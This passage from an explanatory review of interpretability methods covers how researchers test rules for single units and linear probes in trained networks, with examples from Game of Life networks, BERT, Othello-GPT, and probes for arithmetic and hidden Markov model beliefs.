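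The closest thing to a claim about a single unit is Gray's description of unit 20, in the second layer of one model, as a parity neuron. Its average activation was 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when the XOR was 0. It may be a parity neuron, but these averages don't prove it. If all windows are equally common, a unit whose activation is 4 on the window 111 and 0 on the other seven has the same averages, even though it detects only one pattern.

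That alternative is worth taking seriously because a ReLU unit is active only when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If its inputs were just the three separate bits, it could not be active on all four windows with an odd number of ones and inactive on the other four. Either earlier steps had already combined the bits, or unit 20 responds to only some of the four odd windows. Testing each of the eight possible windows in many surroundings, and recording the results in a truth table, would show which explanation is correct.

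The study gives good evidence about what the transformers' outputs compute, but much less about what their units do. Gray accepts this limit.

### A transformer built by hand

Gray also proves that one transformer layer (attention followed by a layer of ReLU units) can compute any rule on three binary cells. His construction is a useful example of a network whose units have clean truth tables.

Code each cell as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Two attention heads copy the neighbours' values to the current position, one from the left and one from the right. To make this possible, Gray represents position j in a row of W cells as the angle 2πj/W on a circle. The left-hand head at position i gives position j the score

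α cos(angle[j] − angle[i − 1])

which is highest when j is the left neighbour. Increasing α concentrates more of the attention there. The copy is never perfect, but it only needs to have the right sign. If 90% of the attention goes to a neighbour with the value +1, and every other cell is −1, the average is still 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. (On a row of 101 cells this takes an α of about 1,500, because adjacent positions have nearly the same angle.)

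Eight ReLU units then detect one pattern each. With perfect copies, the detector for three live cells is

ReLU(L + C + R − 2)

For (+1, +1, +1) the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the unit's activation is 1. If any cell is −1, the sum of the three is at most 1, so the total is at most −1 and the activation is 0. The detector for 010 is ReLU(−L + C − R − 2), and the other six follow the same pattern, with a minus sign for each cell that should be −1.

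The threshold still works when the copies are imperfect. If the neighbours' values are at least 0.8 in size, a matching window gives a total of at least 0.6, since the centre cell is exact, while any other window gives at most 1 + 1 − 0.8 − 2 = −0.8. Normalisation doesn't shift the values, because Gray stores each number next to its negative, which keeps the average at zero. It only rescales everything by a positive factor, which the threshold can take into account.

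Finally, the output adds the detectors for windows that should give 1 and subtracts those for windows that should give 0. Changing these eight signs can make the network compute any of the other 255 rules. For Rule 150 alone, four detectors would be enough, with a negative constant to make the output negative when none is active.

The proof shows that a transformer can contain such a circuit. It isn't evidence that training produces one, and Gray doesn't claim that his trained networks contain one.

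### Every unit on all 512 windows

Gilpin had already used a complete list of windows to examine trained networks. He trained 2,560 convolutional networks on automata with a 3 × 3 window. To get rules of varying complexity, he started from the rule that always outputs 0 and changed the output for one randomly chosen window at a time to 1, until all 512 windows gave 1. He repeated this five times. Each network had 12 hidden layers of 100 units, and he trained it until it predicted every cell of a validation set correctly.

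He then recorded which of the 1,200 units were active for each of the 512 windows. Since all the networks got the right answers, any differences between these patterns reflect how the networks represented the rule. A layer that matches every window to its own template has 512 distinct patterns of active units, while one that groups windows with the same output has fewer.

In nearly all the networks, each window produced a unique activation pattern across the whole network, even when the rule gave 0 for every window and the network didn't need to tell them apart. Early layers responded differently to almost every window. Later layers responded identically to many windows if the rule was simple, and to far fewer if it was complex. Gilpin concludes that simple rules lead to something like a step-by-step search, and complex ones to something closer to template matching.

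The patterns show which windows a layer distinguishes, but they don't give a rule for any unit. They also come from very wide networks. Gilpin found that narrower networks didn't train reliably, and that the small ones that did learn their automata had no apparent pattern in their internal structure.

### Why small networks struggled with the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, a cell is alive at the next step if it has exactly three living neighbours, or if it has two and is already alive. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the weights of a very small network by hand to compute this rule. If n is the number of living neighbours and c is the cell itself, its two window units are

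A = ReLU(n + c/10 − 3) and B = ReLU(n + c − 2)

and the next unit computes ReLU(B − 10A). For a living cell with three living neighbours, A = 0.1 and B = 2, so the result is 1. With four living neighbours, A = 1.1 and B = 3, so the result is 0.

These units depend only on n and c, so 18 cases are enough to check them. Checking a trained network requires all 512 windows, because it may weight the top-left neighbour differently from the others, and testing one window for each combination of n and c would miss the difference.

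The hand-built network has 25 weights, including an output step. Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of the same design from random starting weights, and only about 4.7% learned the rule. More than half succeeded once the layers were at least three times as wide. For two steps of Life, none of the smallest networks succeeded, but more than half did at four times the minimum width. For three or more steps, fewer than half succeeded even at 24 times the minimum width. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) also failed to train any minimal network on three or more steps.

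Success depended heavily on the starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had worked, flipped the sign of one and trained again, the network failed about 20% of the time. Success also depended on the mix of windows in the training boards. When 35% of the cells were alive, 14% of the smallest networks succeeded, about three times as many as when 30% were alive. Springer and Kenyon suggest that boards with close to 35% of cells alive contain more of the windows that lead to a living cell.

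They attributed the failures to small networks having too few chances of a lucky start. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, found that the activation function was a large part of the problem. They trained minimal networks on one step of Life with ten different functions, 16 times each. ReLU never succeeded, while squaring the total worked in 94% of runs with the same number of weights. In a further experiment, a quadratic with trainable coefficients succeeded in all 128 runs, using 34 trainable numbers.

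A quadratic might help because a cell should be alive when its neighbour count is neither too low nor too high. A ReLU unit can't rise and then fall as its total increases, so it takes at least two of them to pick out the middle range. One quadratic unit is enough, since 0.5 − (n + c/2 − 3)² is positive in exactly the three cases where the cell should be alive and negative in the other 15.

Ahmed and Davis counted a run as successful if it was perfect on 304 validation boards for two consecutive updates. Those boards contain more than 300,000 windows, but they included evolved states and hand-picked patterns, so some of the 512 possible windows may not have appeared. Testing all 512 directly would have been a smaller and stricter test.

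## Testing rules on windows too numerous to list

A "New York" unit in a language model has a window of two tokens, with about 2.5 billion possible contents, so nobody can write out its truth table. Researchers have to test the rule on a sample of text. A sample can make a wrong rule look right, usually because it contains few of the inputs where the rule fails.

### Scoring a rule on a sample

Suppose the rule is that a unit activates on one particular bigram and nowhere else. In 1,000,000 tokens of text, the bigram occurs 1,000 times and the unit activates 1,200 times, 950 of them on the bigram.

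| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram present | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Bigram absent | 250 | 998,750 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 998,800 | 1,000,000 |

The rule predicts 1,000 activations and 950 of them happen, so its precision is 95%. The unit activates 1,200 times and the rule predicts 950 of these, so its recall is 79%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.86.

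The rule is also correct on 99.97% of tokens, but this is very little evidence for it, because the rule "this unit never activates" is correct on 99.88%.

Some papers swap the roles and measure how well the unit detects the bigram. F1 stays the same, but precision becomes 79% and recall 95%, so it's worth checking which convention a paper uses. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the swapped convention. It searches seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, for units that detect any of more than 100 features.

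They suggest that low scores can help in finding a better rule. High recall with low precision may mean that a unit responds to something broader than the proposed feature, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. For example, one unit in the largest model activated on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another activated on most verbs but not on passive ones.

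Variance explained, unlike precision and recall, doesn't require a cut-off between active and inactive. It is 1 minus the ratio of the rule's average squared error to the variance of the activation. If the bigram unit outputs exactly 1 whenever it is active, the rule explains about 75% of its variance.

No rule can explain a larger share of the variance than the Sobol index of its window, because the index is the score of the best possible rule for that window. If the index here were 0.80, then 20 of the 25 percentage points that the rule leaves unexplained would come from text outside the window. A better rule about the same two tokens could explain at most the other 5.

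Strong activations dominate this measure. Suppose the 950 activations on the bigram have size 10 and the other 250 have size 1. A rule that predicts 9.5 for the bigram (the average over its 1,000 occurrences) and 0 for everything else explains about 95% of the variance, although it misses 250 activations. A high cut-off has a similar effect. If we count only activations above half the maximum, the 250 weak ones are excluded and the rule's recall rises from 79% to 100%.

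The mix of inputs in the test set matters just as much. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. But in raw text, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 title tokens and a million others, and a unit might activate on every title token and on 1,500 of the others. A test set with 1,000 random tokens of each kind would contain only one or two of those 1,500, so the F1 score would be above 0.99. In the whole corpus, though, only 40% of the unit's activations would be on title tokens.

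### Inputs that break one condition

Random text is also a weak test of whether a unit activates only when every part of its rule is met. The most informative inputs for a "New York" unit are near misses, such as "New Jersey" and "Duke of York", which each satisfy half the rule. If the unit also activates on "New Jersey", it may be detecting only "New".

Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound terms this way, including "prime factors" and "social security". For each, they looked for units that activated on the full term but not on its first word followed by something else, or on its second word preceded by something else. They found many units that made this distinction almost perfectly.

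In a larger and more varied sample of text, these units activated on a huge range of unrelated phrases. One unit in the second layer of Pythia 70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Researchers can use near misses to show that both words of "prime factors" are necessary, but they need a large and varied sample to find a second trigger unrelated to either word.

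A rule that fails for each unit alone can still hold for a small group of them. Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three units that all responded to "social security" and to many other things. Because the units' other triggers differed, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. We would expect this if the layer stores these phrases in superposition.

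Near misses can also be edits of ordinary text. Sellam and colleagues proposed making two kinds of edit at the same position. If the rule is "this unit detects conjunctions", replacing "and" with "or" should change the activation little, while replacing it with "chicken" should change it a lot. They tested this on units in their small recurrent network that had high scores for detecting brackets. These units responded quite differently when one bracket was swapped for the other than when a bracket was swapped for a digit. Randomly chosen units showed no such clear difference. When the rule was "this unit tracks the nesting level", the high-scoring units did no better than random ones.

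If the property is continuous, a researcher can vary it gradually and plot the response. Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Detectors* (2020), a study of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. They drew artificial curves and changed the orientation and radius. Each unit responded most to curves near one preferred orientation, and as a curve rotated, one unit's activation fell while another's rose. Drawings like these separate properties that usually occur together in photographs, though they leave out most of what else photographs contain. The researchers therefore also sorted natural images by hand, including ones that activated a unit only weakly. (A follow-up in 2021 examined the weights that produce these units.)

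### Screening many units against many rules

Researchers often don't know in advance which unit might follow a rule, so they test every unit. DeepBase, which Sellam and colleagues presented in 2018, was an early general system for doing this. The user supplies a network, some data and a list of rules written as short programs, and the system scores each unit against each rule.

In one benchmark on a network that completes SQL queries, Sellam and colleagues scored 512 units against 190 rules, using about 890,000 characters. The rules came from SQL's grammar. For each grammatical element, such as a WHERE clause, one rule output 1 throughout the element and another output 1 only at its first and last characters. This gave 97,280 unit-rule pairs, and the researchers warn that some pairs in such a search will match by chance.

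Suppose we test 3,072 units (one layer of a small language model) against 100 rules, and accept any match that would arise by chance with probability at most 0.001. That makes 307,200 tests, so we should expect about 307 matches even if no unit follows any of the rules.

We can remove nearly all of the false matches by recording the matching pairs and retesting only those on text that wasn't used in the search. Of 307 false matches, we would expect about 0.3 to pass again.

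A rule can have a low p-value and still fit poorly. With a million independent tokens, a correlation of 0.0033 is enough to reach p = 0.001, and a rule with that correlation explains about 0.001% of the unit's variance. (Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so real p-values are even less trustworthy.) A screen therefore needs a minimum fit, chosen in advance.

Fresh data also can't expose a wrong rule if they contain the same coincidence that made the rule seem to fit. For example, the units that seemed to signal a nesting depth of 4, but were apparently just detecting the character 4, would still have matched the depth rule on new strings of the same kind.

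An untrained network with the same architecture is another useful control. Sellam and colleagues compared a trained English–German translation network with an untrained copy, using rules about parts of speech, punctuation and phrases. Only the trained network had single units that correlated highly with a rule. But a classifier using all 1,000 units could detect simple features, such as full stops, in the untrained network too. For such features, a good score for a group of units is weak evidence of what the network learned.

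Biologists run a similar screen on networks that read DNA. Each unit in the first convolutional layer, usually called a filter, responds to a short stretch of sequence. A filter 19 letters wide has about 275 billion possible windows, so researchers collect the sequences that activate it strongly, summarise them as a motif (a pattern giving the preferred letter at each position), and search a database of motifs that known proteins bind to.

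Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation Learning of Genomic Sequence Motifs with Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this method on artificial sequences containing motifs they had inserted, so they knew which matches were correct. Whether the filters matched depended heavily on the architecture. Many networks follow the first layer with a step that keeps only the highest activation in each stretch of positions. When the stretches were long, later layers lost the exact positions they would need to assemble a motif from pieces, and the filters tended to learn whole motifs. When the stretches were short, the filters tended to learn fragments. Both kinds of network classified sequences about equally well.

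So a filter that matches nothing in the database may still contribute to detecting a known motif. Koo and Ploenzke reported in 2021 that an exponential activation function in the first layer also makes filters more likely to match known motifs. Both results suggest that the match rate depends partly on design choices, so it isn't a simple measure of how much biology a network has learned.

### Token detectors in language models

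In text, the simplest rule has a window of one token. *Neurons in Large Language Models* reports a search for units that follow such rules in OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. The search started with units for which one to five tokens account for most activations. For each unit, it kept only the tokens that activate the unit in at least 95% of their occurrences. The unit qualified if those tokens together accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

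These conditions require at least 95% precision and 95% recall. The unit in the worked example would just meet the first and clearly fail the second. The first also works as a natural redraw test, because the surrounding text differs each time a token occurs. The sample of more than 5 million tokens was fairly varied, with encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems, online discussions and computer code.

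In the largest model, with 66 billion weights, 5,351 units passed. They were only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million units, but together they covered more than 10,000 different tokens. Most of these units detected variants of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". The researchers left out the token that marks the beginning of a text, because many units activate mostly on it. So the claim that these units activate only on their own tokens has at least one exception.

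The weights leading out of each detector show that it makes some next words more likely. The "weather" detector, for example, raises the probability of "patterns" and "conditions". More surprisingly, over 80% of the detectors also make the tokens that activate them less likely to come next, so the "weather" detector lowers the probability of "weather" itself. The researchers interpret this as the model removing information about the current word as it prepares to predict the next one.

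### Building a rule for every unit

Most units need rules about more than one token, and writing thousands of these by hand is impractical. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, built a tool that writes them automatically. Running it on every unit of a six-layer language model with 3,072 units per layer took about 48 hours on one graphics card.

For each unit, the tool starts with ten passages that activate it strongly. It cuts each passage down to the token with the highest activation, then restores the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value. Next it replaces each remaining token with a blank to see which ones affect the activation. A second language model suggests substitutes for these tokens, and the tool keeps any that still produce at least half the original activation. Finally it merges the results into a graph of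 tokens and the contexts they require, which can predict the unit's activation on new text.

Foote and colleagues tested each graph on ten other passages. They counted a unit as active if its activation exceeded half its maximum, and scored only tokens on which the unit was active, since a graph that always predicted "inactive" would otherwise have scored very well. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables. One stored each token's highest activation in the ten training passages and ignored context, while the other also required the five preceding tokens to match.

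| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Single-token table F1 | Table with context F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Sixth | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both tables in every layer, but they did much worse in later layers than in early ones. Precision alone is a poor guide to performance. In the first layer, the table with context had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.13, because it made few predictions and nearly all of them were right. The single-token table had the opposite problem, with a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.45.

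Units in later layers depended on longer stretches of text, and not always on a fixed window. One responded to "category: reptiles", and did so more strongly if the letters "idae", as in the scientific name for geckos, appeared at a variable distance before it. Another responded to many kinds of tokens as long as they were part of a repeated sequence, a rule that no list of tokens can fully express.

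Even the first-layer scores probably overstate how well the graphs describe the units. The training and test passages both came from the 20 passages that activated the unit most in the whole training corpus, so the scores don't measure how well a graph describes weaker activations. The model also had an unusual activation function that discourages units from responding to several unrelated things, and Foote and colleagues expect their method to do worse on ordinary models. Since 2023, many researchers have had language models write such rules in words instead.

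### A subnetwork that predicts from one token

A rule can also describe a group of weights. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for groups of weights in a language model that predict the next token from the current one alone. For example, if we know how often each word follows "New" in ordinary text, we know what such a group should predict after "New", regardless of the words before it.

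To find such a subnetwork, they froze the model and multiplied each weight by a number between 0 and 1, except for the weights that turn tokens into activations and back and those used in normalisation. They trained these numbers to make the model's output match the bigram frequencies, with a penalty for using many weights, and gradually forced each number towards 0 or 1. The weights whose numbers ended at 1 formed the subnetwork.

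The measure of success was how closely a subnetwork's surprisals correlated with those of the bigram frequencies. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the eligible weights reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The comparison with the full model is essential because some tokens are easy for almost any model to predict. About 10 million weights were enough to reach nearly the best possible correlation in every model, whatever its size.

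A correlation of 0.959 leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained. It would also not change if all the subnetwork's surprisals were too high by the same amount. Chang and Bergen say a direct comparison of the predicted probabilities gave similar patterns.

The bigger worry is that, with hundreds of millions of weights to choose from, the search might find a subnetwork for almost any simple rule. It found bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, although their correlations were lower. Finding a bigram subnetwork in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

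Ablation gives better evidence. Removing the bigram subnetwork harmed predictions on 1.2 million held-out tokens about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that Chang and Bergen had selected to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork shared 38% of its weights with the one selected to preserve normal behaviour, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

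These results show that the weights are important, but they don't quite show that the model uses them to make bigram predictions. Without these weights, the model repeats a single common token. If the rest of the model still worked, losing the bigram frequencies should cause far less damage than this, so the weights probably have other functions too.

Most of the subnetwork's weights lie outside the attention layers, and the largest share is in the first layer of units. In the full models, the first layer also produced a sharp shift from activations that resemble the current token towards ones that resemble the next. Chang and Bergen point out that this shift happens much earlier than expected from the work on OPT, which found token detectors that promote next words in many layers. The two findings are compatible if the first layer does most of the conversion and later detectors refine it,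 but neither study tests this.

### Local rules in a board game

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. There are 1,036 such patterns, and for any given square, 15 to 18 of them can make a move there legal.

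A team studying the network in 2024 checked whether single units detect these patterns. On 60,000 board positions, 610 units each predicted, with an F1 score above 0.99, whether the board contained any of a group of patterns that make the same move legal. In three of the later layers, such units covered about 75% of the patterns. These rules are local on the board but not in the input, because a square's contents can depend on moves from much earlier in the game.

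The team had to exclude trivial successes from units that were active at every move of every game. Each of these units perfectly fits the rule "at least one of the 1,036 patterns is present", but because it never switches off, it gives the rest of the network no information about which moves are legal.

Another unit, in the second layer, follows a very narrow rule. It activates when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's internal record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's piece". The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The unit also activates when B4 or C4 holds the player's own piece, so it sometimes shifts the record the wrong way and later layers have to correct it.

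The team's best guess is that Othello-GPT computes the board state by combining many independent rules of thumb like this one, but they couldn't rule out that it has also learned a single succinct algorithm. High F1 scores don't rule this out, because they show only that certain units follow local rules.

### Rules based on the strongest activations

The most common way to come up with a rule is to look at the inputs that most activate a unit and ask what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can go badly wrong. They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

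In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who had looked at only one of these datasets could easily have reported a clear but wrong rule.

To see how general this was, the researchers compared 25 randomly chosen neurons with 33 random directions, which are weighted sums of all the neurons. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random.

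| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real features of the sentences, but they varied by dataset, and neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron is special.

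Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to where sentences fall in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten furthest in any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of that space, so its furthest sentences will differ from those of another dataset.

They also counted how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both. If the results in the two datasets were independent, we would expect about 6%.

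These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output, not hidden units in the sense used here, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The study is therefore weaker evidence against hidden units being meaningful than its title might suggest. But the unit that responds to both "prime factors" and "Schönhe" is a hidden unit, and its 20 strongest activations would be just as misleading.

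*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly defends the use of top examples. It examines units that help to predict one particular next token, and these units should behave more consistently than most. The top examples for each unit studied came from at least two different parts of a large and varied collection of text, so the pattern wasn't peculiar to one dataset. The study didn't cover weaker activations, which may follow a different rule.

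A better procedure is to sample inputs from the whole range of activations, including zero, and score the rule separately for strong, medium and weak activations. In the worked example, if the 250 unexplained activations are the weakest, the top 20 examples will all contain the bigram and the rule will look perfect. Sampling equally from each quarter of the 1,200 activations, ranked by strength, would expose the problem, because about five in six examples from the weakest quarter would be unrelated to the bigram.

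## Probing hidden states for the variables of an algorithm

To score a rule about a window, a researcher only has to look at the input. Many algorithms also keep track of quantities that appear nowhere in the input, such as a running total, and a network can spread such a quantity over all its units. The usual way to look for one is to train a linear probe, which predicts it from a weighted sum of the network's activations:

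v[t] ≈ w · h[t] + b

where v[t] is the variable's value at step t, h[t] is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the researcher fits.

To get the values of v, the researcher writes the hypothesised algorithm as a program, runs it on many inputs and records every variable at every step. The researcher then runs the network on the same inputs, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. Each sequence belongs entirely to one set, because neighbouring steps of a sequence tend to have similar activations.

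A good score for one algorithm is only weak evidence that the network computes it, because the variables of quite different algorithms are often correlated. Repeating the procedure for a rival algorithm and comparing the scores on inputs where the two algorithms' variables differ is more informative.

### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) applied this procedure to networks that do arithmetic. The networks read expressions such as (10 − (5 + 3)) one symbol at a time and had to output the answer. The expressions contained whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and a pair of brackets around every operation.

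There are at least two ways to evaluate an arithmetic expression with brackets. One strategy solves the inner brackets first. At each opening bracket, it stores the value so far and the pending operator, then starts again from 0. At each closing bracket, it combines the result with what it stored. Another strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It doesn't need to store earlier numbers, but it must track whether the next number counts positively or negatively, since a minus sign in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside.

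Here are both strategies on 5 − (3 − (2 + 1)), without the outermost brackets.

| Symbol read | Inner brackets first: current value | Inner brackets first: stored values | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | none | 5 |
| − | 5 | none | 5 |
| ( | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| − | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| ( | 0 | 5, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| + | 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5, 3 | 5 |
| ) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
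| ) | 5 | none | 5 |

After "5 − (3 − (2", the first strategy has a current value of 2 and has stored 5 and 3. The second strategy's running total is 5 − 3 + 2 = 4, because the two minus signs before the 2 cancel. Both strategies end at 5, so we can't tell from the answer which one a network follows.

The strategies differ only when a bracket opens after a number. In ((5 − 3) − 2), the nested bracket comes first, so both the current value and the running total go from 5 to 2 to 0, and the expression can't be used to compare the strategies at any step.

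A researcher can also choose prefixes that agree on one strategy's variables and differ on the other's. For example, "9 − (6 − (1" and "5 − (3 − (2" have the same running total, and in both, a number that follows a plus sign next would be added to that total. A network that kept only a running total and the signs could treat the two prefixes identically from then on, while one that solved the inner brackets first would have to represent them differently.

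### What the probes found

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), each with 15 hidden units. GRUs are recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of the old state they keep. The training set contained 3,000 expressions at each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers), and the test expressions had up to nine numbers. Most of the GRUs performed well on new expressions, although their errors grew slowly with length.

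The researchers began by plotting the activations of the best GRU. Two of its units changed sharply whenever the running-total strategy would switch between adding and subtracting. The output layer gave one of these units a negative weight and hardly used the other. Such plots suggest hypotheses, but they cover few examples and miss any variable that the network spreads over several units, so the researchers then used linear probes.

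On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, probe predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total but only 0.52 with the current value of the inner-brackets-first strategy, so they explained at most about 90% and 27% of the variance. Both strategies' probes used the same 15 activations and the same simple form, which makes the comparison much better evidence than either score alone. Even the 0.52 correlation may not reflect an inner-brackets-first strategy, because the two variables are equal for parts of many expressions. A probe for the sign of the next number was 98–100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

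The match with the running total wasn't perfect, though. The probes did very well on expressions that nest to the left, like ((5 − 3) − 2), and poorly on those that nest to the right, like (5 − (3 − 2)). This is a problem for the running-total hypothesis, because left-nested expressions can't distinguish the strategies and right-nested ones should be easy for a running total. All their closing brackets come at the end, so it never needs a sign from earlier.

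Part of the explanation may be that the GRU made much larger errors on expressions that nest to the right. If its total is wrong, a probe for the correct total will perform poorly even if the GRU uses the running-total strategy. Hupkes and colleagues leave the question open. They also found that the probe's estimate changed at every symbol, but a running total changes only when a number arrives. They conclude that the GRU roughly approximates the running-total strategy and integrates information more gradually. The evidence against the inner-brackets-first strategy therefore seems stronger than the evidence for an exact running total.

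(They also trained networks whose architecture follows the brackets, so that solving the inner ones first is the only option. These networks represented every phrase with just two numbers. The researchers could see how they combined phrases by plotting what the weights did, and didn't need probes.)

### Controls for a probe

A probe can predict the number of open brackets very well from a recurrent network's state even if the network has not learned to count brackets. Probes sometimes do well on networks with random weights, as Sellam and colleagues found with a probe for full stops. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input alone.

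Another option is to train the probe on the raw input, with a separate 0 or 1 for each possible symbol at each position. A linear probe on this input can count open brackets perfectly by giving every opening bracket a weight of +1 and every closing bracket a weight of −1. A good score on the network's activations therefore wouldn't show that the network had computed anything.

The running total is different, as four short expressions show:

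5 + 3 = 8, 5 + 4 = 9, 5 − 3 = 2, 5 − 4 = 1

Replacing 3 with 4 raises the answer by 1 after a plus sign and lowers it by 1 after a minus sign. In a weighted sum of the raw symbols, the replacement has the same effect after either sign, so no linear probe on the raw input can get all four combinations of sign and number right. If a linear probe on the activations gets them all right, something in the network has combined the sign with the number. In a network with several layers, an earlier layer can serve as the baseline instead of the raw input, as in Gray's probes for XOR, which stayed at chance until the second layer.

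Shuffling the training labels is a check on the probe's own flexibility. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe such a test for probes on language models in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They randomly reassign the correct values among the training examples, refit the probe with the same settings, and score it on test examples with the correct values. The shuffled probe should explain almost none of the variance, because it has nothing to learn beyond the average value.

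This criterion is easy to meet. Almost any real relationship between the activations and the variable will satisfy it, including one already present in the network's input. For example, a probe for open brackets would satisfy it on the raw input.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a harder test in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label, but unlike shuffled labels, the memorised labels also apply to new sentences. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. If a probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also got 92% of the arbitrary labels right, its selectivity would be only 5 percentage points, and it might have reached 97% largely by memorising words.

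Low selectivity suggests that the probe is too powerful. A large enough probe could run the whole algorithm itself, as long as the activations preserve the input. This is why Hupkes and colleagues use a linear probe. Dai and colleagues restrict theirs further by giving it only the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, often just eight.

A limited probe, such as a linear one, may miss a variable that the network does represent. This can happen when the researcher describes the variable in the wrong terms. The first study of Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of legal Othello moves, recovered the board with probes that contained a hidden layer of ReLU units. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* later showed that linear probes were enough if they predicted whether a piece belonged to the current player or to the opponent, instead of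 whether it was black or white. A piece's colour depends on an XOR of whether it belongs to the current player and whether black is about to move, and a weighted sum of those two facts can't compute an XOR.

### Hidden Markov models in language models

Dai and colleagues used probes to compare rival algorithms inside ordinary pre-trained language models. They gave the language models sequences generated by hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state produces a visible symbol at each step and then changes at random, both with fixed probabilities.

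The best possible predictor keeps a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the state stays the same 90% of the time. X produces the symbol A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while Y does the opposite. If X and Y are equally likely at first, seeing an A raises the belief in X to 80%. Allowing for a possible change of state lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the next symbol is B, the belief in X becomes

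(0.74 × 0.2) / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 42%

Each update combines the previous belief with the new symbol, so it is a recursive transition function.

The researchers tested 12 open language models with up to 8 billion weights on 75 hidden Markov models, without any extra training. The language models' predictions generally approached the best possible as the sequences got longer. No known algorithm matched these predictions in every case. The researchers ruled out an algorithm that repeatedly re-estimates the hidden Markov model's probabilities, because it did well on very short sequences, where the language models did badly. The remaining candidates were methods that predict from the last few symbols, and a "spectral" method that updates a state using statistics about pairs and triples of symbols.

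In Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers, a linear probe with 243 directions could recover the optimal belief for a three-state hidden Markov model almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. With only nine directions, the probe did well in the early and late layers but not in the middle ones. These results alone might suggest that the model tracks the optimal belief from nearly the first layer.

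### Decodable but not used

To test whether the model used what the probes had found, Dai and colleagues copied activations from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. They focused on two kinds of hidden Markov model. In one, the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good prediction requires a long stretch of the sequence. In the other, the state changes quickly and the latest symbol nearly reveals it.

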